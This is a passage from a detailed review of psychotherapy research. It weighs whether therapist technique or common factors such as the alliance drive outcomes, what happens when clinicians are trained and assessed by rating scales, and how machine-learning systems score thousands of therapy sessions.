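Bruce Wampold and Zac Imel argue that technique matters little compared with what all good therapies share, such as the alliance, the therapist's empathy and an explanation of the problem that the client finds believable. Treatments based on very different theories produce similar results, and all of them do better than no treatment, so the ingredients that make each treatment distinctive can't account for most of the benefit. On this view, a rater who carefully scores guided discovery is measuring something that makes little difference to outcomes.

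The published averages give this argument some support. Competence explains less of the variation in outcomes than the alliance does, and less than empathy, which explains 7.8%. Power and colleagues also report that some therapists consistently get better results than others, and that these differences account for roughly 5% of the variation. They say researchers attribute the differences mainly to interpersonal skills and attitudes. But the client's belief in the treatment, also a common factor, explains only 1.4%.

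The argument from equal results is weaker than it looks. Two drugs can relieve the same illness equally well through different mechanisms, and that doesn't make their ingredients irrelevant. Equal average results between treatments are also little evidence of whether it matters how well a therapist delivers any one of them.

A better test puts technique and alliance in the same analysis. Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues did this in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (1996), with 30 clients from the trial that Feeley and colleagues later used. They coded half an hour of an early session (the fourth to the seventh) for each client. Clients with a better alliance ended treatment less depressed on a clinician's rating (a correlation of 0.59). Clients who were more emotionally involved in the session reported less depression at the end (0.47). The one cognitive technique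 they measured was associated with *more* depression on the clinician's rating (0.44), but this link was no longer significant once they accounted for the alliance.

The alliance strongly predicted outcome in Castonguay's study of these patients but did not predict it in Feeley's. Feeley and colleagues attributed the difference to method. They rated the second session and counted only improvement after it, while Castonguay's team rated a later session and used depression at the end of treatment as the outcome. A patient who had already improved by the sixth session could have had a better alliance because of that improvement.

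In the study by Don and colleagues, patients rated the alliance on a questionnaire with some items about working together with the therapist and others about how helpful the therapy was. At the end of treatment, only the helpfulness ratings were significantly related to earlier improvement. Patients who say that therapy is helping may simply be reporting that they feel better.

But the alliance doesn't seem to be just a by-product of recovery. *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes of cognitive behaviour therapy* (Wade and Waller, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 20 studies of eating disorders. Early improvement predicted a stronger alliance (coefficient 0.19), and a stronger alliance predicted later improvement (0.13). A second meta-analysis, covering depression, anxiety and other disorders, found the same two-way pattern in the first seven sessions. The early alliance mattered less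 in therapies with a strong behavioural component, such as CBT.

The common-factors argument, then, is too strong for CBT with depressed clients. In several studies, adherence or competence in early sessions has predicted later improvement, and the alliance has often predicted it no better. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* cites a study of 69 depressed patients and 18 CBT therapists in which patients did better with more competent therapists. The argument is harder to dismiss for other treatments, where competence often shows no link with outcome.

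Researchers may never fully separate technique from the alliance. As Power and colleagues point out, giving a client a convincing reason for an exercise is a technical skill, and it probably also helps the client and therapist agree on goals, which is part of the alliance. If good technique improves the alliance, controlling for the alliance removes some of technique's effect. The smaller competence correlations in studies with that control are therefore consistent with either side's view.

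### Giving each client what they need

Therapists adjust the amount of each technique during treatment according to how the client is doing, whereas researchers in a drug trial can fix the dose. In a 1994 paper titled "Disabuse of the drug metaphor", William Stiles and David Shapiro objected to treating the amount of a technique like a drug dose. Stiles and colleagues call the therapist's adjustment "responsiveness". If good therapists give each client about as much of a technique as that client needs, the amount need not correlate with outcome, even when the technique works.

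In this invented example, a therapist gives more thought-testing exercises to clients who would otherwise improve less. The last two columns show each client's improvement on a depression questionnaire if each exercise adds two points to that improvement, and if each adds one.

| Client | Improvement without exercises | Exercises given | Improvement at 2 points each | Improvement at 1 point each |
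|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| **Correlation with number of exercises** | | | **0.00** | **−0.88** |

The exercises help every client in both cases. But a researcher who saw only the number of exercises and the final improvement would conclude that the exercises were useless in the first case and harmful in the second. The researcher is missing the information in the second column, which nobody can observe directly.

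Random assignment solves this problem because the therapist no longer decides who gets the technique. The 2001 trial that compared MI with sympathetic listening comes close to this design. MI did better, even though ratings of MI competence barely correlate with outcome across studies. Responsiveness is one possible explanation for both results.

This explanation fits the results for adherence much better than those for competence. A rater counting exercises will give client A's therapist a low score, but a rater judging competence should give credit for seeing that client A needed only one. The CTRS item on strategy, for instance, covers choosing a suitable approach for the patient. Good therapists should therefore score well on competence with all their clients, however much technique they use. In practice, the rater may have heard only one session and may not know what the client needs,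 so the score could still depend partly on how much technique the therapist used.

The bigger weakness of the responsiveness explanation is that it fits almost any correlation. A positive correlation could mean the technique works, and a zero or negative one could mean it works and therapists are using it sensibly. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure what clients need before treatment or assign the amount of technique at random. Without such a test, responsiveness is a good reason not to treat a zero correlation as proof that the technique fails, but it isn't evidence that the technique works.

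Wade and Waller already advise therapists to adapt the protocol to the patient rather than adhere to it rigidly, and they include this among their ten competences.

### When more technique makes things worse

All the main averages rest on the assumption that if some adherence is good, more is better. Barber and colleagues questioned this in a 2006 study of individual drug counselling for cocaine users. Power and colleagues summarise the result as a curve, in which moderate adherence may give better outcomes than either low or high adherence.

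An ordinary correlation can miss such a curve. Suppose five therapists score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for adherence, and their clients improve by 6, 10, 12, 10 and 6 points. The correlation is zero, although you could predict the clients' improvement exactly from their therapist's adherence. The correlation would be strongly positive among the first three therapists and strongly negative among the last three, so studies of differently trained therapists could get opposite results from the same curve. Researchers can test for a curve by adding the square of the adherence score to their analysis, but a meta-analysis of ordinary correlations can't detect it.

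The curve in Barber's study might have several causes. Therapists may follow the manual most closely with clients who are doing badly, as responsiveness would predict. Or too much technique may hinder clients' progress.

Castonguay's team looked for signs of the second possibility in their recordings. They counted how often therapists pointed out that one part of a client's life affects another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Therapists did this about 20 times, on average, in the half hour the researchers coded. To find out why this technique was associated with worse outcomes, they examined the 15 sessions in which therapists used it most. Nine of these had a below-average alliance.

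In eight of the nine, the therapist kept returning to the client's distorted thoughts while the client disputed their relevance or resisted working on them. One client had seen her husband driving with another woman and was very upset. She wanted to talk about it, but the therapist tried to fit the event into the cognitive model, in which a situation leads to thoughts and the thoughts lead to emotions. Whenever she talked about her distress again, the therapist brought the conversation back to the model, and her objections seemed to prompt the therapist to explain it again.

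In two of the eight sessions, the therapist treated tension with the client as another product of the client's distorted thinking. In the ninth, the therapist pressed a reluctant client to apply for jobs and stressed how much better he would feel with more income.

When they did this, the therapists were following Beck's guidelines at the time, which told them to respond to a client's opposition by challenging the client's distorted views of the therapy. A rater scoring adherence could have given them credit for it. A therapist who stopped to ask the client what had gone wrong between them might have scored lower.

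In the other six sessions, which had above-average alliances, therapists focused on clients' beliefs just as heavily, but the clients took an active part in testing those beliefs. In five of the six, the therapist also talked a lot about what the client could do, often to cope with a difficult relationship such as a troubled marriage. Only one of the nine strained sessions included much talk of this kind.

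This is persuasive as a description of how adherence can go wrong, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The technique was significantly linked to only one of the six outcome scores tested. A test of whether its effect depended on the alliance was not significant (*p* = 0.13), which Castonguay and colleagues attribute partly to the small sample. Power and colleagues cite a later study by Barber's group, of psychodynamic therapy for cocaine dependence, as suggesting the opposite, that adherence helps more when the alliance is poor.

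Outcomes can also level off as ratings rise, without getting worse. Feeley and colleagues suggest that clients may need a certain minimum of warmth and empathy, and that all the therapists in their trial provided it. Differences above the minimum would then have no effect on outcomes. The same could be true of competence, which would fit tentative evidence from England's national programme that only therapists with the highest or lowest ratings got unusual results.

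### The same therapist with different clients

Session scores could be linked to outcomes in two ways. Therapists with higher average scores could get better results than other therapists, or each therapist could get better results with the clients whose sessions scored higher. For CBT skills, Uhl and colleagues (2022) found only the second link.

If each therapist's scores vary from client to client, the average is weak evidence about the therapist, but a particular score may be evidence about the treatment that client is getting. This fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that most of the variation in CTRS scores lies between sessions by the same therapist. It also fits the study of 57 patients, who improved more than usual after sessions that used more cognitive methods than usual.

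The lack of a link between therapists is less informative. Studies usually have far fewer therapists than clients, and an average based on a few sessions is unreliable, so a real difference between therapists would be easy to miss. The link within therapists may reflect differences between clients, because a motivated client can make a therapist look skilful and would probably improve more anyway. Comparing clients of the same therapist removes differences between therapists, but those clients can still differ in motivation.

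### Which explanations leave the scales useful

Noise and restricted range are the most favourable explanations for anyone who uses the scales. If either is right, the ratings measure something that matters, and services could learn more by scoring more sessions from a wider range of therapists. If the benefit of greater skill levels off, the scales could identify therapists who fall below an acceptable minimum but couldn't rank the rest.

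If the curve is real, an adherence score is still useful, but only if nobody treats the highest score as the best. Responsiveness is a bigger problem for scales that count techniques, because a good therapist's count should be high with one client and low with another. Competence ratings could still be useful if raters knew enough about each client to judge what was suitable.

If the common-factors argument is right, the technique items are nearly worthless as measures of benefit. The items on understanding and collaboration would still be useful, though a short client questionnaire might do the same job more cheaply. If therapists score well mainly because their clients are already improving, a high score could still indicate that treatment is going well, but training therapists to score higher would not help clients.

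For CBT with depressed clients, the studies of early sessions are the best evidence that technique itself helps, and noise and restricted range probably hide some of the effect. This reasonably supports using ratings to discuss particular sessions with a therapist, but it is weak support for ranking therapists by their average scores or assuming that a therapist who raises a score has helped the client.

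## What happens when clinicians are trained and judged by the scales

A score that correlates with good outcomes in ordinary practice can stop doing so once therapists are trained to raise it. Suppose counsellors who reflect a lot are mostly patient people, and their patience is what helps their clients. Reflections will then correlate with improvement. A course that doubles the number of reflections will raise the score, but it may not make the counsellors more patient.

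Training studies can show what else changes when a clinician's score goes up. Some of the most detailed are of motivational interviewing (MI), because its coders count both the counsellor's statements and the client's replies.

### A two-day workshop for probation staff

*A small study of training in motivational interviewing* (Miller and Mount, 2001) followed 22 probation counsellors through a two-day workshop, and 15 of them completed the study. Each recorded a session with a real client before the workshop, interviewed an actor playing an offender just after it, and recorded another real client three or four months later.

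Between the first and last recordings, the number of MI-consistent responses rose by 47% and the ratio of reflections to questions rose by 76%. But MI-inconsistent responses, such as confronting the client, did not fall significantly, and the counsellors dominated the conversation as much as before. Their clients voiced no more change talk and no less resistance. The study had so few counsellors that it could have missed a modest change in the clients, though not a large one.

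A summary score can hide this kind of partial change. At the start, about 64% of the counsellors' classifiable responses were MI-consistent. For every 100 responses, if the 64 consistent ones rise by 47% to 94 and the other 36 stay the same, the MI-consistent share rises to 72%. A trainer looking at the percentage would see progress even though clients heard as many confrontations as before.

The counsellors reported large gains in their own skill. According to Miller and colleagues, the counsellors left the workshop less interested in further training. The researchers offered up to six free follow-up consultations, but the median number attended was zero.

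Drug and Alcohol Findings' *How does motivational interviewing work?* reports that one rating got worse after the workshop, with raters finding the counsellors less genuine than before. When the counsellors heard this, they explained that the new approach felt unnatural. This is plausible for people whose job gives them power over their clients, since "it's up to you" can sound false coming from a probation officer.

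### Feedback, coaching and what real clients said

Miller and colleagues ran a trial in 2004 to find out what clinicians need beyond a workshop. They recruited 140 licensed professionals who treated substance use problems and wanted to learn MI, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group got only a book and training videos until after the four-month assessment. The other four attended a two-day workshop. Of these, one got nothing more for eight months, one received written feedback on its recordings, one received up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one received both feedback and coaching.

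The feedback reports compared each counsellor's scores with those of experts and with target levels. Every coaching call included a role-play. The table gives ratings for MI spirit, which run from 1 to 7 in this trial, with 5 as the standard for proficiency.

| Group | Counsellors | Spirit before | Spirit with an actor, after the workshop | Spirit at 4 months | Sent a usable 4-month recording | Real clients' speech at 4 months |
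|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and videos | 23 | 3.65 | Not yet trained | 4.13 | 100% | No significant change |
| Workshop only | 24 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 58% | No significant change |
| Workshop and feedback | 33 | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 70% | No significant change |
| Workshop and coaching | 34 | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 82% | No significant change |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 26 | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 69% | More change talk, less resistance |

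The workshop had a large immediate effect, but counsellors who got no follow-up lost about a third of their gain on this measure. Miller and colleagues describe this workshop-only group as returning to its starting level, which is a little too strong. *An evaluation of workshop training in motivational interviewing* (2004) found a similar partial loss within two months among 22 clinicians who interviewed simulated patients.

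The evidence for feedback and coaching is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers compared the four trained groups on all six measures together, they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.74). Only 14 counsellors in the workshop-only group sent a usable recording, so the trial had little chance of detecting one.

The results for client speech matter most here because they are the closest the trial comes to measuring outcomes. Right after the workshop, actors playing clients produced more change talk and less resistance than before in every trained group. But the researchers noticed that the actors tended to repeat the same script whoever interviewed them. With real clients four months later, only the group that received both feedback and coaching did significantly better than at the start (*p* = 0.006). The four trained groups combined did not (*p* = 0.08).

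A *p*-value of 0.006 would survive a correction for testing five groups, so this result probably isn't a fluke. But it comes from comparing 18 counsellors with their own earlier recordings, and Miller and colleagues do not report a test of whether this group's clients changed more than the other groups' clients. When groups change by similar amounts, the change can easily be statistically significant in one and not in another. The counsellors also chose which session to send in, after the workshop had taught them to recognise change talk. That could have helped every trained group, so it doesn't readily explain why only one improved.

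The counsellors changed differently from the probation staff. They already made plenty of MI-consistent responses and did not significantly increase them, but they made fewer inconsistent ones. A counsellor can therefore raise the percentage of MI-consistent responses either by adding good habits or by dropping bad ones, and the client's experience is quite different in the two cases.

A later analysis of the trial's recordings casts some doubt on whether dropping MI-inconsistent habits always helps. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings, Theresa Moyers, Miller and a colleague rated how far clients cooperated and opened up. Neither MI-consistent nor MI-inconsistent responses had any overall link with these ratings, but empathy, warmth, genuineness and MI spirit were strongly linked to them. Among the most socially skilled counsellors, MI-inconsistent responses such as warning clients or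 offering unrequested advice were associated with greater client engagement.

One plausible reason is that a caring counsellor who says "I'm worried about you" sounds honest, whereas one who holds that back to follow the rules may not. This is one study, and an engaged client may not go on to drink less, but it suggests a counsellor can lose marks while doing something useful.

### Choosing which session to send

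Miller and colleagues tried to stop counsellors from aiming at particular scores. Everyone saw a sample feedback form, but the researchers didn't tell them which of its many measures were the main ones. However, the researchers also asked for each counsellor's best session, and they say the recordings show an ability to demonstrate motivational interviewing on demand.

Despite repeated reminders, the share of counsellors who sent a usable recording fell from 76% at four months to 54% at eight and 45% at twelve. In the group with both feedback and coaching, only 10 of 26 sent one at eight months. Everyone in the untrained group sent one at four months, because they had to submit a recording to get into their own workshop.

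Counsellors who sent recordings had earlier scored about the same as those who didn't. The dropouts therefore don't seem to have been unusually weak or strong at that point, but their earlier scores can't show how they were working by the time the others sent recordings.

Choosing which session to submit could change a therapist's score a lot. CTRS scores from the Beck Community Initiative imply that one therapist's scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of roughly 9 points. A therapist who averages 33 and submits the best of five sessions would score about 43 or 44 on average, above the pass mark of 40.

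That calculation assumes that therapists know which session a rater would like best, and they may not. If their ranking of their sessions correlated with the rater's at only 0.2, picking their favourite of five would add about 2 points instead of 10. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation within one therapist's sessions, but comparisons between clinicians suggest that it could be low.

At the start of the 2004 trial, counsellors' agreement with the statement "I feel proficient and able to use MI in practice" correlated at 0.21 with rated MI spirit and at 0.33 with the reflection-to-question ratio. Those who called themselves good listeners reflected no more per question than the others, and a slightly smaller share of their reflections was complex. *Self-Report After Randomly Assigned Supervision Does Not Predict Ability* bases its conclusion on a study of 96 clinicians from 26 community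 programmes.

Seeing their scores doesn't seem to make clinicians better at judging their own sessions. In *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 134 staff at Swedish state care institutions to ordinary group supervision or to monthly phone supervision based on coders' scores of their sessions. After a year, the correlations between self-ratings and coders' ratings ranged from −0.32 to 0.29 across nine measures in the scored group, and from 0.08 to 0.70 in the other group. The difference between the groups was not reliable, and 40% of the staff had dropped out, but there was no sign that scored feedback had made self-ratings more accurate. It had not raised skill more than ordinary supervision either.

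The staff never got to compare their self-ratings with the coders' scores, and Beckman and colleagues think the comparison might help. If it did, it would also make clinicians better at picking the session that will score well.

### A year of training in a manual

Training was brief in both the probation study and the 2004 trial. In the Vanderbilt II project, eight psychiatrists and eight psychologists spent about a year learning time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, a short form of psychodynamic therapy in which the therapist looks for a self-defeating pattern in the client's relationships, including the one with the therapist. Before the training, they treated patients in their usual way. They then attended two-hour training sessions every week, and afterward treated new patients with the new method.

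This design avoids some of the problems with the MI studies. Raters scored the third session of each treatment, so therapists didn't choose their best sessions. The raters didn't know whether a therapist had been trained yet or what the researchers expected to find. But the project had no untrained comparison group, so other things that changed over the year could explain some of the results.

Henry, Strupp and colleagues (1993) report in *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* that therapists' technique moved closer to the manual, with more open-ended questions and more exploration of the therapeutic relationship. But the researchers also found that therapists unexpectedly treated their patients worse. They warn that dictating particular behaviours to achieve adherence may worsen other parts of therapy.

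In a companion paper with the same main title, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) looked at which therapists had changed. The average adherence score rose from 113 to 153, nearly two standard deviations. Almost all of the increase came from the eight therapists taught by one of the two trainers. Their average rose from 113 to 181, while the average for the other trainer's eight rose from 113 to 125.

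Even the adherence score depended heavily on who taught the manual, although the two trainers had written it together and taught from the same curriculum. A colleague listened to 40 hours of recorded training to find out how they differed. The more successful trainer set specific tasks, stopped the tape to ask therapists what they had been thinking, told them exactly which remarks were good, and treated them as novices. The other spoke to therapists as fellow experts and discussed the patient in broader terms.

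The deterioration was also uneven. Before training, therapists filled in a questionnaire about how they treat themselves at their worst. Nine of them were hostile to themselves, and after training raters counted about nine more remarks per therapist in this group that sent mixed messages, such as offering help and criticism at once. Among the seven therapists who were kinder to themselves, the number fell slightly.

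Therapists generally talked more after training, which explains some of the increase in mixed messages. Across the whole group, mixed messages did not rise as a share of what therapists said, but they did among the self-hostile therapists.

Four of these nine were both self-blaming and self-controlling, and their adherence rose most. Henry and colleagues suggest that such people monitor themselves closely and fear disapproval, which makes them both good at following a manual and prone to treating patients badly. If they are right, this would help explain why adherence has so little connection with outcome. But the idea is based on only four people, and nobody measured whether they feared disapproval.

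The training did not clearly benefit patients. Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, compared the two patients each therapist treated before training with the two treated after it. At the end of therapy, the patients treated after training had no better outcomes. A year later, they did score better on measures of how dependent they were on other people. With about 32 patients in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a large improvement, of around 0.7 standard deviations.

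Bein and colleagues also reviewed the 32 cases treated after training and judged that most of the therapists had not reached basic competence in the method. Yet the adherence score had risen by nearly two standard deviations by then, so anyone relying on it would have thought the training had worked very well. Because most of the therapists fell short of basic competence, a defender of manuals can fairly argue that the project never tested what competent therapists would achieve.

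### Actors and farmers

Many programmes rate clinicians in role-plays, which are easier to arrange than recordings of real clients. The best comparison of the two is *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023), a study of 36 Swedish cattle vets, half of whom had completed MI training. The vets advise farmers on herd health, and farmers, like drinkers, often don't make changes they know they should make. The vets recorded 106 phone consultations with actors and 170 visits to real farms, and professional coders scored all of them with the MITI.

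| Average per consultation | With actors | With farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Partnership (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Cultivating change talk (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Attempts to seek collaboration | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Questions | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Reflections | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Persuading without permission | 6.4 | 5.3 |

The vets seemed much better at MI with actors than with real farmers, at least on the overall ratings. Partnership was a whole point lower with farmers, which is a very large drop on a five-point scale. But the vets made more reflections with farmers, and the ratio of average reflections to average questions was about 0.58 with actors and 0.66 with farmers. A programme that relied on this ratio might conclude that the vets did slightly better on farms.

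Bard and colleagues stress that the vets' ranking was similar in both settings, since only 5 of the 36 changed skill group. That figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because all 18 untrained vets were in the bottom group in both settings. The five who changed were therefore more than a quarter of the 18 trained vets. The researchers had also set lower thresholds for the farm visits so that the vets would spread across the groups. They cite two earlier studies that compared clinicians' scores with actors and with real clients. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.27 in one study and averaged about 0.4 in the other.

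The setting could account for much of the difference. The consultations with actors were by phone and covered one problem, while a farm visit could cover several, with animals and paperwork to deal with as well. The vets also knew the farmers, and may have returned to their usual role as the expert giving instructions. Role-plays can probably show what a clinician is able to do, but they are a poor guide to how clinicians work with real clients.

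### Whether clinicians play to the raters

It is well documented that clinicians choose their recordings, change some habits but not others, and score differently in different settings. The claim that they change their behavior to impress the rater is mostly an inference.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is close analysis of how people talk while being assessed. Bard and colleagues cite an analysis of simulated general practice consultations in which health professionals exaggerated their empathy, apparently because they thought the assessment required it. A similar analysis of role-played police interviews found behaviour "unpacked more elaborately, exaggeratedly or explicitly" than in real interviews. Both analyses looked at role-plays, not at therapists recording sessions with their own clients.

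The vets provide some evidence against the idea. The gap between actors and farmers was about as large among vets not yet trained in MI, who could hardly have been aiming at a coding system nobody had taught them. They may still have been on their best behaviour, as most people are when they know they are being recorded.

Deliberate performance is also hard to tell apart from learning. A counsellor who tries to reflect more because a coder will be listening is doing what the trainer asked, and reflecting more might become a habit. The probation staff who felt unnatural after their workshop may have been performing in this way without meaning to fool anyone.

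A better test would compare the sessions clinicians submit with sessions researchers pick at random from the same caseloads. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, selection is the safer explanation for scores that look too good, because it requires no assumption about motives and researchers have often explicitly asked clinicians to select sessions.

### Whether supervision reaches the client

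If training therapists to a scale teaches them something useful, their clients should do better, and a few experiments have tested whether they do. In one of these, a trial by Weck and colleagues, feedback made trainees more competent, but their patients recovered no better.

*Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* describes 67 trainees who treated 114 patients over 20 sessions. Trainees in the feedback group received five written assessments based on videos of their sessions.

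The gain in competence is hard to interpret, though, because the feedback covered items of the cognitive therapy scale and the researchers used the same scale to measure the gain. A trainee told to review homework more carefully will score better on homework, and the total will go up whether or not the trainee has become a better therapist in any wider sense.

*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (2025) combines experiments like this on many types of supervision. It includes 32 studies, 13 of which had results that could be pooled. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with signs set so that positive numbers favour supervision.

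| Outcome | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 |
| Alliance | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 |
| Patient's symptoms | 9 | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.48 |

None of the three results is statistically significant, though the one for symptoms is borderline. An effect of 0.24 would be a worthwhile benefit, since it would mean that the average patient of a supervised therapist ends up better off than about 59% of comparison patients. The reviewers rate the certainty of all three results as very low, because the studies had serious weaknesses and disagreed with one another.

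The averages may also be too low, because many of the studies compared two similar forms of supervision, such as sending the therapist written prompts during the session and going over the video afterwards. Supervision had a significant effect on competence (0.95) when compared with no supervision, but that estimate came from only three comparisons. The equivalent figures for symptoms appear to contain a misprint, since one estimate is exactly equal to an endpoint of its interval.

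If the benefit to patients is real, higher competence scores probably don't explain much of it. Even if the usual correlation of 0.17 were entirely causal, the gain in competence would account for only about a third of the improvement in symptoms. A supervisor can help in ways that ratings of the therapist don't measure, such as by noticing that a patient is getting worse. The estimates are too rough to settle this, but they are a reason not to treat supervision trials as evidence for the scales.

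In one study in the review, researchers randomly chose which patients therapists would discuss in supervision. The patients they discussed did no better than the others. Supervision may not have helped, or the therapists may have applied what they learned to all their patients.

### The case for training to a scale

Supporters of the scales can answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that many of the items describe things worth learning. If a counsellor stops confronting people, or a cognitive therapist starts asking patients what they thought of the session, clients will notice the change, and the score rises because the therapist has got better at the job. Teachers of any complex skill break it into parts and give feedback on them, and practising the parts separately does not make musicians, for example, worse players.

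Some of the evidence supports this. In the 2004 trial, real clients responded better only in the group with the most training. Several counsellors in that trial later changed jobs, and told the researchers that learning MI had made them realise how unhappy they were with the authoritarian style of their old workplaces. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the training changed more than how these counsellors behaved when they were being rated.

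The trained vets who scored highest heard about 50% more change talk from real farmers than the untrained vets did, whether the researchers ranked them on their work with actors or with farmers. The farmers also expressed somewhat more sustain talk, though not significantly more, and the share of change talk hardly changed. The increase is weaker support than it first appears, because the share of change talk predicts what clients do later and the amount does not.

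Gains can also last if training continues. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* (Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues, 2010) followed three counsellors on Sweden's telephone service for people giving up smoking. The counsellors had continuing supervision, and coders scored three sessions from each of them at each of 11 points over two and a half years. Their average skill improved throughout. Three people are too few to generalise from, but this is the opposite of what happens after a workshop with no follow-up.

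*A systematic review of evidence-based practice implementation in drug and alcohol settings* describes a larger trial in which clinicians in ordinary community programmes learned to deliver a brief treatment based on MI. When clinicians delivered it more faithfully, their clients' motivation increased more and the clients did better on some outcome measures. Here too, motivated clients may have made it easier for their clinicians to get high ratings. Another trial in the same review found that clinicians taught by a trained colleague became more faithful to MI than those who studied alone, although this approach took a lot of training and money.

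So training to a scale sometimes teaches real skill, but the score rises whether or not it does. Scores rose for the probation staff, whose clients responded no differently, and for the Vanderbilt therapists, most of whom had not learned the therapy. They also rose for the counsellors in 2004 whose clients did respond. Only evidence from outside the therapist's own score, such as the clients' speech or a review of whole cases, distinguished these groups.

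A service that wants skilled clinicians can make it harder for them to target the score. It can avoid telling them which measures count, as Miller and colleagues did, and it can pick the sessions itself. Bard and colleagues suggest assessing clinicians continually, for example with every fifth client, instead of at fixed times they can prepare for.

Miller and colleagues also changed what they taught. After the disappointing study of probation staff, they stopped promising that trainees would leave the workshop proficient. They told trainees to treat change talk as a sign that they were on the right track and resistance as a signal to try something else, so that they could keep learning from their clients. Counsellors who learn this way get feedback in every session, including unrecorded ones.

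## Ratings by machine over thousands of sessions

Human raters are expensive, so studies of therapist skill have usually been small and have often scored only one session per client. Software can score every session a service records at little extra cost. Researchers can therefore study therapists in ordinary services, most of whom were never selected or supervised for a trial, and in numbers large enough to detect very weak links between their scores and client outcomes.

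### From a recording to a score

A system of this kind must first identify who said what. Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, used one at a university counselling centre in the western United States. An earlier project had built the system and tested each stage.

The software finds the speech in the recording, separates the two voices and transcribes the words. It identifies the therapist's voice by comparing the words with two language models, one trained on therapists' speech and one on clients'. It then divides the speech into statements, gives each therapist statement a single label, such as "open question", and scores the whole session for empathy.

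| Stage | Result when tested |
|---|---|
| Detecting speech | 82% to 85% accurate |
| Sorting speech into two voices | 7% to 8% error |
| Transcribing the words | About 30% word error |
| Deciding which voice is the therapist's | No errors |
| Labelling open questions | F1 of 0.83 |
| Labelling reflections | F1 of 0.61 |
| Scoring empathy from 1 to 5 | Within one point of the human score 85% of the time |

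F1 combines the share of real reflections that the software finds with the share of its reported reflections that are real. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.61 means that the software finds 61 of every 100 real reflections, and that 39 of every 100 it reports are not reflections.

Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. If a client says "I can't keep doing this" and the transcript has "I can keep doing this", only one word in five is wrong, but a statement for change now reads as a statement against it. Transcripts also lose some information, such as the rising tone that turns a reflection into a question without changing its words.

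The empathy test is easier to pass than it looks. The software's empathy scores averaged 3.86, with a standard deviation of only 0.33. If human scores cluster the same way, a program that gave every session a 4 would also be within one point of the human score most of the time.

Random labelling errors matter less than these figures suggest, because they partly cancel out when averaged over many statements. Zhang and colleagues had about 1,400 labelled statements per client, far more than human coders could practically label. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. If the software regularly mistranscribed a therapist with an unfamiliar accent, that therapist would seem to ask fewer questions than they did in every session.

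The software's developers trained it on 242 sessions that human coders had scored with the MISC in six clinical trials, then adjusted it on 50 from the counselling centre. It can apply those coders' standards to thousands of new sessions, but its ratings are not independent evidence that the coders' judgements were right.

Newer transcription software still gets many words wrong. Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, compared automatic transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions with transcripts made by people and found a word error rate of 27%. The sentences still had much the same meaning, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity. That is reassuring for judgements about a whole session, but less so for labels that would change if the software missed a single "not".

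### Ninety thousand typed sessions

Typed therapy skips the first few stages, because the conversation is already text and the system records who wrote each message. In *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020) used records from an English service in which patients and CBT therapists exchange instant messages at an agreed time. They began with 17,572 patients and 90,934 session transcripts, and analysed the results of 14,899 patients.

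A psychologist labelled the therapists' words in nearly 300 sessions using 24 categories, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*. The researchers trained a model on these labels and applied it to the remaining sessions. They then tested whether patients who received more content in each category were more likely to improve reliably on depression and anxiety questionnaires, meaning by more than measurement error could explain.

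| Therapist content | Odds ratio for reliable improvement (95% interval) | Odds ratio for engagement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CBT change methods | 1.11 (1.06 to 1.17) | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.27) |
| Content unrelated to therapy | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) |

Change methods are cognitive and behavioural techniques, such as looking for other explanations of an upsetting event. Engagement here means only that the patient attended at least two treatment sessions. Reviewing homework, setting goals at the first session and setting an agenda were also associated with improvement.

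An odds ratio of 1.11 is small. If 60% of patients would otherwise improve, an increase in change methods, presumably of one standard deviation, raises that to about 62.5%. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.06, which is also the average correlation between adherence and outcome in Power and colleagues' review. Adherence is a closer comparison than competence because the model measured how much technique therapists used, not how well they used it. The correlation in the review was not clearly different from zero, but the interval here, converted in the same way, runs from about 0.03 to 0.09.

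The large sample gives good evidence that a link exists in this service and that it is weak. Ewbank and colleagues go further, saying their findings support the principle that change methods help produce improvement. The data fit that principle, but cooperative patients may also have left more time for technique, as in the smaller studies. A patient who is late or whose connection keeps failing gets more messages unrelated to therapy, and the same problems could hold back recovery whatever the therapist does.

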